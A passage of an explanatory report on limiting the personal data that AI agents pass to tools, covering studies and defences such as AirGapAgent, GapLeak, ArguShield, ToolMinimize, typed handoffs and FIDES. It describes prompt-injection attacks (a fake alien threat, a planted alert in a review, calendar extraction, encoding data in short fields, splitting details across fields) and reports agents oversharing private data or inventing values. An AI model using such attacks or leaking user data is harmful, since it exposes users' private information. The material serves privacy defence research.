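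AppCensus reported the problem to Google in February 2021 and published it about two months later, when Google had still not fixed it. Google stopped the logging after Lyons and colleagues disclosed their findings. AppCensus's evidence concerns what companies could have learned from the logs, not what any company did learn. AppCensus described the leak as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in the design. That distinction is fair, but an excluded field protects people only if every part of the system leaves it out, including the parts that engineers use for debugging.

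The exclusions also had drawbacks. The GAO, the US government's audit office, found limited data for judging whether exposure notification apps worked. Some critics objected to the ban on location data because health authorities routinely collect it when they trace contacts by hand.

### Why agents make minimisation harder

Exposure notification had a single purpose, so engineers could decide in advance which data it needed. An agent receives requests in ordinary language, and the data it needs depends on what each request means. It needs no medical history for "book me an eye test", but it does for "book whichever check-up I'm overdue for". Both requests may end in the same tool call with the same five fields.

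Kochar and colleagues list three unsolved problems that follow from this: determining which data a request calls for, keeping irrelevant data out of the model's reasoning, and limiting each tool's permissions before anyone knows exactly what the task will require. Older systems avoided much of this difficulty because people declared the purpose in advance, whereas an agent has to work it out from a one-sentence request. Lahjouji and Colaco, for example, describe "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and a record of consent to the data and check them at each access.

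Agents also create records in more places. In one of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, an agent researched a phone across eight technology publishers and attached a privacy signal to each request. Publishers that honoured the signal stopped logging, but the model provider's software still recorded which publishers the agent had contacted, in what order, and what it had asked them.

An early approach was to have a separate model decide which data to share. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) considered a look-up table listing the private data for each situation, but rejected it because it could handle only the fields and situations foreseen when it was written. The paper's design instead uses two language models. The *minimiser* reads the user's task and full profile and selects the data that the task needs. The other model receives only that selection and talks to the outside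 party.

If *t* is the task, *U* the user's data, *q* the outsider's question and *M* the minimiser, the two designs differ as follows:

- ordinary agent: answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*)
- AirGapAgent: answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*))

The question *q* never reaches the minimiser *M*, so an attacker cannot influence which data *M* releases. The attacker may still deceive the model that handles the conversation, but can obtain only the data that model holds. If an honest outsider needs more data, as when a doctor asks about a patient's lifestyle, the system refers the request to the user.

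Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on 20 invented people, each with 26 pieces of personal information, and on tasks such as booking a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment. In one attack, the restaurant claimed that aliens would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. With ordinary questions, an agent based on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. Attacks that invented a new context like this reduced the figure to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attacks.

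The result is good evidence for the separation, but weaker evidence that a model can judge what a task needs. A language model labelled which data was appropriate for each task, so the 97% partly measures agreement between models. The profiles were also tidy lists of fields, whereas a real user's information is scattered through emails and documents.

The protection also assumes that the agent cannot get the withheld data elsewhere. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang et al., 2026) studies agents that fill in web forms and distinguishes the sources an agent is *authorised* to use from those it can *reach*. For example, a user returning a product might give the agent only the item, the purchase date and the reason, while remaining logged in to an account with a full order history and payment details. If the form has a field for something the user left out, the agent may search the account for it. While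 searching, it reads other private information, which it may then enter in the form's optional fields. A form whose wording encourages extra detail can cause this without prompt injection.

Cheong and colleagues tested six models in three agent frameworks on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. The over-disclosure score combines how many kinds of sensitive information an agent disclosed with how sensitive they were. In the product-return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero when the user had supplied everything the form required, and 58.1% when one item was missing.

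A missing field didn't always have this effect. In the job application, three models invented an email address instead of searching for the real one. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing. The study's definition of "unauthorised" is strict, because it covers every optional field. Agents filling in the medical form almost always counted as disclosing other people's data, even on the neutrally worded version, because they completed the fields for family contacts.

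Telling the agents which sources to avoid helped only partly. Under explicit restrictions, 77% of completed tasks still involved disclosure, and the rate of successful tasks fell to 30%. Part of that fall probably reflects how the test defines success, since an agent that obeys a restriction by leaving a required field blank fails the task. A check that removed unauthorised content just before submission prevented over 96% of the disclosures without lowering the success rate further. Any such check requires a list of what the task authorises. Cheong and colleagues drew one up in advance for their four forms, but an agent on an unfamiliar website would not have one.

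### Measuring what a task needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, tried to find the minimum by experiment. They took messages containing personal details and removed as much as they could before a model's answer got worse. For each detail there are three possible actions:

- *retain* it, as in "bus driver";
- *abstract* it, as in "someone who drives for a living";
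- *redact* it, replacing it with a placeholder such as "[OCCUPATION]".

Let *x* be the message, *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) the actions chosen for its *n* details, and *τ*(*x*; *a*) the edited message. *F* is the model that answers, and *R* puts the original details back into its answer wherever a placeholder or abstraction appears. The problem is then:

maximise Priv(*τ*(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(*R*(*F*(*τ*(*x*; *a*)))) ≥ *γ*

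Priv measures how well the edited message protects privacy, Util measures how useful the restored answer is, and *γ* is the lowest acceptable usefulness. Usefulness takes priority because the formula selects the most private message only from those whose restored answers meet this minimum.

Trying every combination could take 3ⁿ attempts, so Zhou and colleagues use a two-stage method called freeze-then-search. Suppose Maria Lopez, a bus driver in Leeds, asks a chatbot how often she should have her eyes tested.

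1. **Freeze.** The program redacts and then abstracts each detail separately, leaving the others unchanged. If both edits spoil the answer, it freezes that detail as "retain". Suppose that redacting Maria's job spoils the answer but abstracting it does not. The job then stays in the search, with "abstract" as its starting point.
2. **Search.** The program starts with the most private version still available, which here has no name, no city and an abstracted job. If the answer is good enough, it stops. Otherwise it creates new versions, each relaxing one detail by one step, such as changing the redacted city to "a city in the UK". It tries the most private version first and continues until one works.

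A small language model chose the more private of two versions. Its choices matched human judgements in 71% of cases, and in 89% of the cases where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other. GPT-4o judged whether an answer to an open-ended request was still good enough. For exam questions, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

The messages came from four datasets: 176 from ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat, both collections of real chatbot conversations; 108 medical exam questions from MedQA; and 110 legal questions from CaseHOLD. Zhou and colleagues ran the search separately for nine models. The table gives the share of personal details that received each action.

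| Model | Conversations: redact | Conversations: abstract | Conversations: retain | Exam questions: redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
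| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

In conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details, compared with 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Size explains only part of this difference, since EXAONE Deep 32B needed more details than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The exam results are less informative about ordinary use because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times. They also caution that some models may have been trained on the questions.

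Redaction hid most details from other models that tried to guess them. In the WildChat messages, an attacking model's first guess at a name was right 90.3% of the time before editing and never afterwards. Abstraction was less protective. Attackers recovered 5.6–14.9% of abstracted details and 2.7–7.7% of redacted ones, depending on the dataset.

The search itself cannot protect a user, however. For conversations, it compares each new answer with the model's answer to the original message, so the model receives every detail at the start. A practical system would have to predict the minimum before sending anything. When Zhou and colleagues asked the nine models to do this in a single attempt, the models most often overshared compared with the minimum found for GPT-5. They tended to abstract details that they could have redacted, even when told that redaction protects more. Some predictions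 hid more than the search had and still produced a good answer, so the search doesn't always find the true minimum, and the models may overshare more than these results show.

This casts doubt on designs like AirGapAgent, whose minimiser also has to predict what a task needs. Such a design can still keep an attacker from influencing which data it selects, but it may select more than the task needs.

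The results also complicate the GDPR's rule, which ties necessity to a purpose, because the data needed for the same purpose varied with the model. If the clinics replaced a small model with a stronger one, a field they could once justify might become unnecessary, even though the purpose and the form had not changed. It is less clear whether the law would let them keep the small model and collect more data to compensate. One of the GDPR's introductory recitals suggests that organisations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. A stronger model that needs less data might count as such a means.

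But a stronger model is not always more private. A small model that needs Maria's job and city can run on her phone, so neither detail has to leave it, while a large one that needs only her job usually runs on a company's servers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using both, with a small model on the user's device editing each message before a large one receives it. Because the minimum differs between models, they recommend that each provider release a predictor made for its own model.

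## Free-text fields as a way around exclusions

The clinic's closed fields keep excluded data out of a booking call, but the "notes" field can let it back in.

### How much a string can carry

Information theory measures this gap in bits. One *bit* is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a field with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because halving the world's population 33 times leaves one person. English text carries roughly one bit per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's experiments around 1950. The figure is low because English is predictable, so most readers who see "appointm" can supply the next three letters.

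| Content | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4 | at most 2.0 |
| Age band | 6 | at most 2.6 |
| Service | 12 | at most 3.6 |
| Time slot | 100 | at most 6.6 |
| All four fields together | 28,800 | at most 14.8 |
| One person among everyone alive | 8 billion | 32.9 |
| A 40-character note in ordinary English | | about 40 |

The four closed fields together fall 18 bits short of identifying someone, and a short note can make up the difference. The 39-character note "Twin sister of the mayor, needs parking" contains no name, address or diagnosis, but anyone who knows the clinic's town can identify the patient.

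A note can carry this much information but usually carries less. For example, "Thank you very much, see you on Tuesday!" has 40 characters and identifies nobody. A closed schema does not guarantee anonymity in a smaller group, because singling out one of 20,000 patients takes only 14.3 bits, which the four fields could in principle supply. But it does let a reviewer calculate in advance the most information those fields can carry.

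A short length limit doesn't restore that ceiling, because software doesn't have to write in English. A character chosen freely from the 95 printable ones can carry up to 6.6 bits, so six characters can give everyone on Earth a different code. An assistant hijacked through prompt injection could send such a code in a field too short for a patient to explain anything.

### Comments in customer files

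People misused comment fields long before agents did. In February 2019, France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, published advice on comment fields where staff write notes about customers. The law firm Fasken (2019), which cites the advice, recommends drop-down menus of objective assessments, and regular automated checks of the words in comment fields. It also reminds companies that customers can ask to see what staff have written about them. A drop-down menu turns the comment into a closed field, just as a software interface can replace strings with types.

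Later that year the CNIL ruled on Futura Internationale, a company with about 75 employees that installed insulation and heat pumps. A woman had complained that its call centres kept phoning her after she objected. According to the CNIL's *Délibération n°SAN-2019-010 du 21 novembre 2019* (2019), inspectors found insults and remarks about people's health in the company's customer-management software, where call-centre operators could type comments for Futura's staff to read.

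The CNIL held that this broke the GDPR's minimisation rule, because insults were by nature inadequate for managing customers and nothing in the case justified recording anyone's health. Futura missed the deadline for deleting the comments but purged them during the sanction proceedings. It also showed the software's users an information banner. The commissioner investigating the case was satisfied and withdrew a proposed order about the comments.

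The sanctions committee considered a notice to staff insufficient, given what operators had already written, and imposed the order anyway. Futura had to install a binding mechanism that either blocked certain terms as someone typed them or automatically reviewed all recorded comments every day. Blocking prevents a breach, while a daily review may leave a forbidden comment readable for hours. After a one-month grace period, the company also faced a penalty of €500 for each day it failed to comply with the decision's orders. Its €500,000 fine is a poor measure of the penalty for the comments alone, because it also covered six other breaches of the GDPR, including ignored objections to marketing calls and poor cooperation with the regulator.

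Both mechanisms rely on a deny-list, which matches words regardless of their meaning. A filter for medical terms would miss "hasn't managed the stairs since March" and might block "lives in the heart of the village". Such a filter suits an insulation company fairly well, since medical words rarely belong in its files. A clinic would have more trouble, because its staff sometimes need to record that a patient uses a wheelchair or cannot hear well.

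The CNIL was still dealing with this problem in 2024. Its review of that year, *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2025), reports ten decisions under its simplified procedure that punished failures to minimise data. Examples include excessive comments, recording entire phone calls and filming employees continuously at their desks, but the review doesn't specify how many of the ten decisions concerned comments.

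### How agents fill in text fields

An agent can draw on much more material than a call-centre operator, including a user's profile, earlier conversations and the results of previous tool calls. Many tools also give it a free-text field where it can put that material. In a paper presented at a July 2026 workshop on privacy in language processing, Shayesteh and Wilson examined 2,344 specifications for Actions, the connections through which customised versions of ChatGPT use outside services. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) reports Shayesteh and Wilson's finding that 36.9% of the specifications expose at least one weakly constrained free-text field, such as "query", "notes" or "context".

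Some of these fields are unavoidable, since a search tool can hardly work without a query. The count also shows only how often such fields occur, not how much private data passes through them. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, examined the data itself by giving three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as a request for the weather near a doctor's office. They marked in advance which details each tool needed. They ran every request twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with instructions to minimise sensitive data, including concrete examples. The table gives the share of tool calls that contained at least one unnecessary sensitive detail.

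| Model | Ordinary prompt | Privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

In one call to a weather service that needed only the city, a model gave a hospital's full street address and added "cardiology appointment at 2pm" in a field called "context". All three models named a calendar event "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman" when "Appointment" would have been enough. The percentages show that models often fill a field because it is available, but they don't describe ordinary use, since the test had only 20 requests, all chosen because they contained personal details.

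Websites can encourage this. Cheong and colleagues, whose agents searched users' accounts for missing form entries, also compared two versions of each form. Both had the same required and optional fields, but the second split them into steps and suggested that extra detail could reduce follow-up or improve coordination. The agents already had all the information they needed, so they didn't need to search further. In the product-return task, the second version raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's over-disclosure score from 2.6% to 91.9% and GPT-5.4's from zero to 85.8%. Three other models stayed at zero, although they completed few of the returns.

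Cheong and colleagues report an average disclosure rate of about 37% in runs that combined this wording with a missing field. When the form was neutral and the user's summary complete, agents finished 83.3% of the tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised in those successful runs. Clinics that want less private data in "notes" could therefore start by changing the text beside the box. "Do you need an interpreter or step-free access?" is less likely to prompt a medical history than "Anything else we should know?"

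### Disclosure without typing

Even without text boxes, an agent could still disclose information through its clicks. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLAGE*, studied shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each of their 180 tasks had an invented user with ten personal attributes, some relevant to the purchase and some not. For example, someone looking for affordable glucose test strips has to reveal an interest in diabetes products, but not a recent divorce. The agents received both kinds of information in a chat history, an email or a plain description. The study tested three OpenAI models, each in two agent frameworks, for a total of 1,080 runs.

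Roh and colleagues sorted disclosures by channel and by directness:

| | Stated outright | Left to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | searching for test strips "for recently divorced women" | searching for "blood glucose for single mom" |
| Clicks and scrolling | choosing a "Recently Divorced" filter | browsing a section of party supplies for single mothers |

A program matched strings to find the outright disclosures, and a language model judged what an observer could infer from the rest. For GPT-4o, the outright disclosures came to these totals:

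| Site and framework | Typed text | Clicks and scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Browser-Use | 182 | 905 |
| Amazon, AutoGen | 4 | 223 |
| eBay, Browser-Use | 58 | 28 |
| eBay, AutoGen | 46 | 342 |

A filter on text fields would have missed most of the outright disclosures in three of the four settings Roh and colleagues studied. They conclude that behaviour reveals about five times as much as typing, but that ratio comes from Browser-Use on Amazon. On eBay, Browser-Use disclosed more by typing. On Amazon, the ratio falls below two to one when inferred disclosures are included, because most of those were typed. The counts also weight all attributes irrelevant to the task equally, so a click on a Bluetooth filter can count as much as a click that reveals a divorce.

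Closed fields limit how much each choice can reveal, but they don't prevent this kind of leak. Clicking a filter is also a choice from a fixed list, and an agent that makes dozens of choices on one site can reveal a great deal.

Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started helped it shop. With Browser-Use, success rose in five of six combinations of site and prompt style, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell by 3.3 points in the sixth. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Browser-Use's success rates rely on the model's self-reports and the researchers knew in advance which details were irrelevant. Still, the result counts against the assumption that giving an agent less information always makes it less useful, since irrelevant details can distract the agent as well as expose the user.

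### Screening each value before it leaves

Since models put too much information in form fields, several designs add a separate check between the model and the tool. Cheong and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, compare each form entry with the summary the user had supplied and clear any optional field containing information that wasn't in the summary. In a test with three models, the average over-disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. Some of the remaining over-disclosure came from GPT-5.4, which had written an employer's name and a job title in the required "professional experience" field. The check never cleared required fields, because doing so would have made the form invalid.

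ArguShield makes a finer decision. It treats the model's tool call as a draft, splits it into individual values and examines three signals for each:

- **Value provenance** is where the value came from: the user's current request, a stored profile, an earlier tool result, retrieved text or the model's own inference.
- **Task relevance** is whether the task requires the value, merely benefits from it, gives no support for it or conflicts with it.
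- **Disclosure boundary** is whether this particular recipient may have the value without further permission, only after the user confirms, or not at all.

A fixed rule then picks one of three actions. *Hide* takes priority and removes any value that is unsupported, conflicting, inferred without good grounds or outside the recipient's boundary. *Keep* sends a value only if all three signals favour it. *Ask* covers values that might help but lack permission, and holds them back until the user approves. At the clinic, the rule might treat a service and two possible notes like this:

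| Proposed value | Provenance | Relevance | Boundary | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service: eye test | user's request | required | permitted | keep |
| notes: "hard of hearing" | stored profile | useful | needs confirmation | ask |
| notes: "probably diabetic" | model's inference | unsupported | not permitted | hide |

The rule always gives the same action for the same signals, and a log records why, so an auditor can check each decision. The signals are harder to estimate. ArguShield traces a value to its source by matching text, and treats anything it cannot match as inferred or unknown. It therefore tends to withhold paraphrases of private details, but also harmless rewordings. To judge relevance, ArguShield also uses each task's success criteria, which a test can supply but an ordinary user's request does not.

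Fu and Fu tested the design on 120 invented tasks, 40 each in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half were standard and half were high-risk, with stricter limits on who could receive which data. The four models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. The comparison included a version with no protection and one that only added a privacy instruction to the prompt. *Unauthorised release* means that the system silently sent a value when it should have asked or hidden the value. The figures are averages over the four models.

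| Protection | Standard: unauthorised release | Standard: task success | High-risk: unauthorised release | High-risk: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Privacy instruction only | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| ArguShield | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The instruction alone leaked least, but it also reduced task completion, by an amount that varied by model. Qwen3.7-Plus still completed 87% of the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed only 55%. A model that leaves out everything personal also leaves out the phone number a delivery company needs. ArguShield lets the model draft freely and then removes unnecessary personal details, which explains why it kept the original success rate.

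That success rate assumes a simulated user who approves every request, but it fell only to about 0.93 when the simulated user refused everything. The assumption matters more for privacy, because the measure of unauthorised release excludes values released after approval. With a user who always agrees, those were about 19% of all proposed values. Real people who approve out of habit would release the same data. Fu and Fu acknowledge that their simulation cannot replace a study with real users.

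The remaining leaks were mostly minor. Of the values it should have withheld on standard tasks, ArguShield released 2% of the medical, financial and similarly serious ones, and 55% of the preferences, scheduling details and other context. These lesser details do little harm individually, but they tend to end up in a "notes" field, and a handful of them can add up to the 33 bits of information that identify a person.

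ArguShield also worked on tool descriptions and tasks its designers had not written. Unauthorised release fell from 0.84 to 0.03 with tool descriptions from 26 public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It fell from 0.75 to 0.13 on 123 tasks from AgentDAM, an existing privacy test for web agents, while task success fell from 97% to 94%.

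The effect of privacy instructions varied widely between studies. Instructions nearly eliminated leaks in Fu and Fu's tests, roughly halved the share of oversharing calls for two of Li and Xu's models, and barely changed it for the third. In a small trial by Roh and colleagues with 13 invented users, telling the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised its oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details. Their instruction was also a single vague sentence, whereas Li and Xu's gave examples. Because the studies also used different models, tasks and measures, they don't show which wording works, but they give developers little reason to rely on an instruction alone.

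### Rewriting what is inside a string

ArguShield handles a string as one value. If a note reads "needs step-free access, recently divorced", it can send the note, hold it or remove it, but cannot send only the half about access. ToolMinimize instead edits the content. It looks for sensitive details in each tool call, works out which ones the tool needs and applies one of four operations to the rest:

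- *removal* deletes an optional field;
- *generalisation* makes a value coarser, such as a city in place of a street address;
- *substitution* inserts a made-up but valid value, such as a dummy email address;
- *truncation* shortens a value, for example by rounding map coordinates.

Li and Xu measure the exposure in a call with a *privacy cost*. For each sensitive detail *p* they multiply its sensitivity *S*, from 1 to 4, by the recipient's exposure level *E* and by *N*, which is 1 if the detail is unnecessary and 0 if the tool needs it:

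privacy cost = Σ *S*(*p*) × *E* × *N*(*p*)

*E* ranges from 0.2 for a program on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-protection agreement. Suppose a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and the agent sends the hospital's name and full address to such a company. The name scores 4 because it suggests a diagnosis, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, totalling 10. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", which reduces the total to zero and still gets the right forecast. A filter that only recognises standard identifiers, such as phone numbers, would have left the hospital's name in place.

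The basic version of ToolMinimize relies mostly on the schema, so it can miss unnecessary details in free text. If a tool needs an email's body, everything in the body is treated as necessary. An email that mentions a "recent job loss" for no reason therefore gets a privacy cost of zero and is left unchanged. An optional step corrects this by asking GPT-4o whether each sensitive detail is essential to the user's task and removing those that are not. This step takes about 0.8 seconds per call, compared with 2 milliseconds for the basic version. It also shows the private text to GPT-4o, which may be a new recipient if the agent itself runs on another company's model.

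On 307 tool calls from three models that were current at the time of the study, the basic version cut the privacy cost by 81–92%, depending on the model, and the extra step raised this to 85–96%. These percentages are not directly comparable with ArguShield's, which count unauthorised releases without weighting them. ToolMinimize's percentages also cover only the details it detected, and any it missed went out unchanged. Its standard pattern-matching found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%.

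Deliberate evasion is harder to stop. Li and Xu disguised sensitive data in ten ways, including look-alike letters and base64, a common text encoding. ToolMinimize detected nine of them but entirely missed the tenth, which split a detail across several fields so that no field contained enough to recognise. Screening also cannot remove text that looks innocuous but lets the recipient deduce something private.

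Li and Xu report that every rewritten call in the main tests remained valid, but a valid call may no longer do what the user wanted. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The four failures were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed an address the service needed. ArguShield could ask the user whether to remove the address, whereas ToolMinimize by default decides without asking. With either tool, the map service still needs both addresses to give directions from someone's home to a rehabilitation clinic.

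## Interfaces that restrict what can be passed

ArguShield and ToolMinimize evaluate each value an agent proposes to send, and they sometimes make errors. Engineers can avoid some of these evaluations by building a prohibition into the interfaces between a system's components. They can replace free text with numbers and fixed choices, so that an attacker's instructions cannot pass through. They can also label data by its source and permitted readers, and check the labels before each action.

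Both methods address a weakness of language models, which receive the user's request and the contents of any emails or web pages as one stream of text, with nothing in it that reliably separates instructions from information.

### Two models in place of one

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the *dual-model* or Dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent into two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The system normally stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.

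Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant to summarise a hospital letter and send the summary to her daughter:

1. The privileged model calls a tool that fetches the letter, and the system stores the text as `letter_1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `letter_1`. The quarantined model writes one, and the system stores it as `summary_1`.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with the daughter's address and the name `summary_1`. The system inserts the summary as the call runs.

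If the letter contains a planted instruction to send the patient's records elsewhere, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The daughter's address comes from the patient's request, which the letter cannot change.

Hidden variables alone are not enough when the next step depends on the text's content. The assistant cannot carry out "if the letter asks for a follow-up, book one" unless the privileged model receives that information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Willison's original design let the privileged model read restricted answers from the quarantined model, such as which of a fixed set of classes a text belongs to. A yes-or-no answer would be enough to decide whether to book the follow-up.

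### Replacing strings with types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, build a general method on such restricted answers. The quarantined model sends the privileged model a short structured message, called a *handoff*, which may contain only four types of value:

- integers;
- floats, which are numbers with a decimal part;
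- booleans, which are either true or false;
- enums, which are choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance.

Most model providers offer a setting that forces a model's output to fit a schema, which can restrict it to types such as numbers, booleans and dates. Any free text stays in hidden variables. The security argument is that a value such as "7", "true" or "Friday 15:00" cannot contain an instruction to delete a file.

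That is clearly right for a score from 0 to 10. It is less clear for integers in general, because the paper's definition sets no maximum and a long enough integer can encode a whole sentence. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to stop attackers from smuggling in encoded text. Giving every integer a minimum and maximum would stop them from doing the same with integers.

They tested the method on three agents. The first shops in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. In the attack, one review of the right product ended with a fake alert that the item was a banned substance and that the agent had to leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined model gives each review two integer scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

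The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email and has access to the user's private calendar. The attacker answers every email by asking for the whole week's calendar, including event descriptions. In the protected version, the quarantined model turns the emails into a list of one-hour slots, and a hidden variable holds the location and other details.

The bug-fixing agent reads a public bug report and edits the code. Jacob and colleagues took 180 real reports and added an instruction to create an unrelated file. The handoff here is more elaborate, giving the type of bug from a list of about 50, the expected difficulty of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning model uses the handoff to draft three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carries it out. An attacker might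 therefore influence which plan the judge picks, but cannot write one.

| Agent | Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Task success, unprotected | Task success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The gains were three purchases out of 500 in shopping and one meeting out of 100 in scheduling, so they show only that protection reduced performance little, if at all. These tasks suit the method because the agent needs facts that fit into types. A time slot, for example, fully describes when someone can meet.

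A bug report is harder to compress, and the protected agent lost about a third of its successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural-language context in real reports. For example, a user might explain that a calendar function should move a monthly payment due on the 31st to the last day of a shorter month. From "Boundary-related issue, lines 210–218", the agent can learn where to look but not what the correct result is. Jacob and colleagues note that the protected agent's 45.0% is close to the 48.0% that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved without protection. That suggests better models will recover some of the loss, but a developer using GPT-5.2 would still lose about a third of the repairs.

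### How FIDES tracks labels

Label tracking leaves strings in place and restricts what an agent may do with them. FIDES, the Microsoft system, gives each piece of data an integrity label, *trusted* or *untrusted*, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. With ⊔ for this combination, called a *join*, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ for two sets of readers:

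- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- *R*₁ ⊔ *R*₂ = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

Labels that can be ordered by strictness and combined in this way form a *lattice*. Suppose the patient, a nurse and a doctor may read a hospital letter, while the patient, the nurse and a receptionist may read a booking note. Only the patient and the nurse may read a summary of both. If the letter is untrusted because it came from an unverified email address, the summary is untrusted too.

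Before each tool call, FIDES can check two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues note that the permitted-flow rule does not stop prompt injection by itself. A hijacked agent could still send messages, but only with information the recipients were allowed to read. The trusted-action rule alone lets an agent send private data to anyone if no untrusted text influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended it.

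In a simple agent, these rules quickly block useful work, because one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore uses hidden variables, as in the dual-model pattern, but only for data that would make the conversation's label stricter. For example, the planning model might read an email's date if it is labeled trusted, but receive only variable names for the subject and body. The decision to call a tool and each argument of the call can then have different labels, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body.

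If the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. Alternatively, it can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the type of the answer. FIDES adds this type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

boolean ⊑ enum ⊑ string

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting:

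1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their contents in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request, and may return only true or false.
3. The planner reads this answer.
4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Strictly, the trusted-action rule forbids step 5, because an untrusted email influenced the decision to create an event. But a policy can make an exception for booleans, since one bit is too little to carry a command. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar.

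Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and on attacks against them. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

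After correcting the benchmark's scoring errors, Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks had succeeded against the simple agent without checks, and none against either agent with checks. With the checks switched off, FIDES still hid data in variables, but 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside.

On average across the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent under the same checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. But FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 34 points fewer than the simple agent without checks. Some of that loss was intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent.

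The perfect security score depends on perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which nobody can do for future attacks. These runs also left out the restricted answer types, so the evidence that those types keep an agent useful comes from Jacob and colleagues' tests, not FIDES.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

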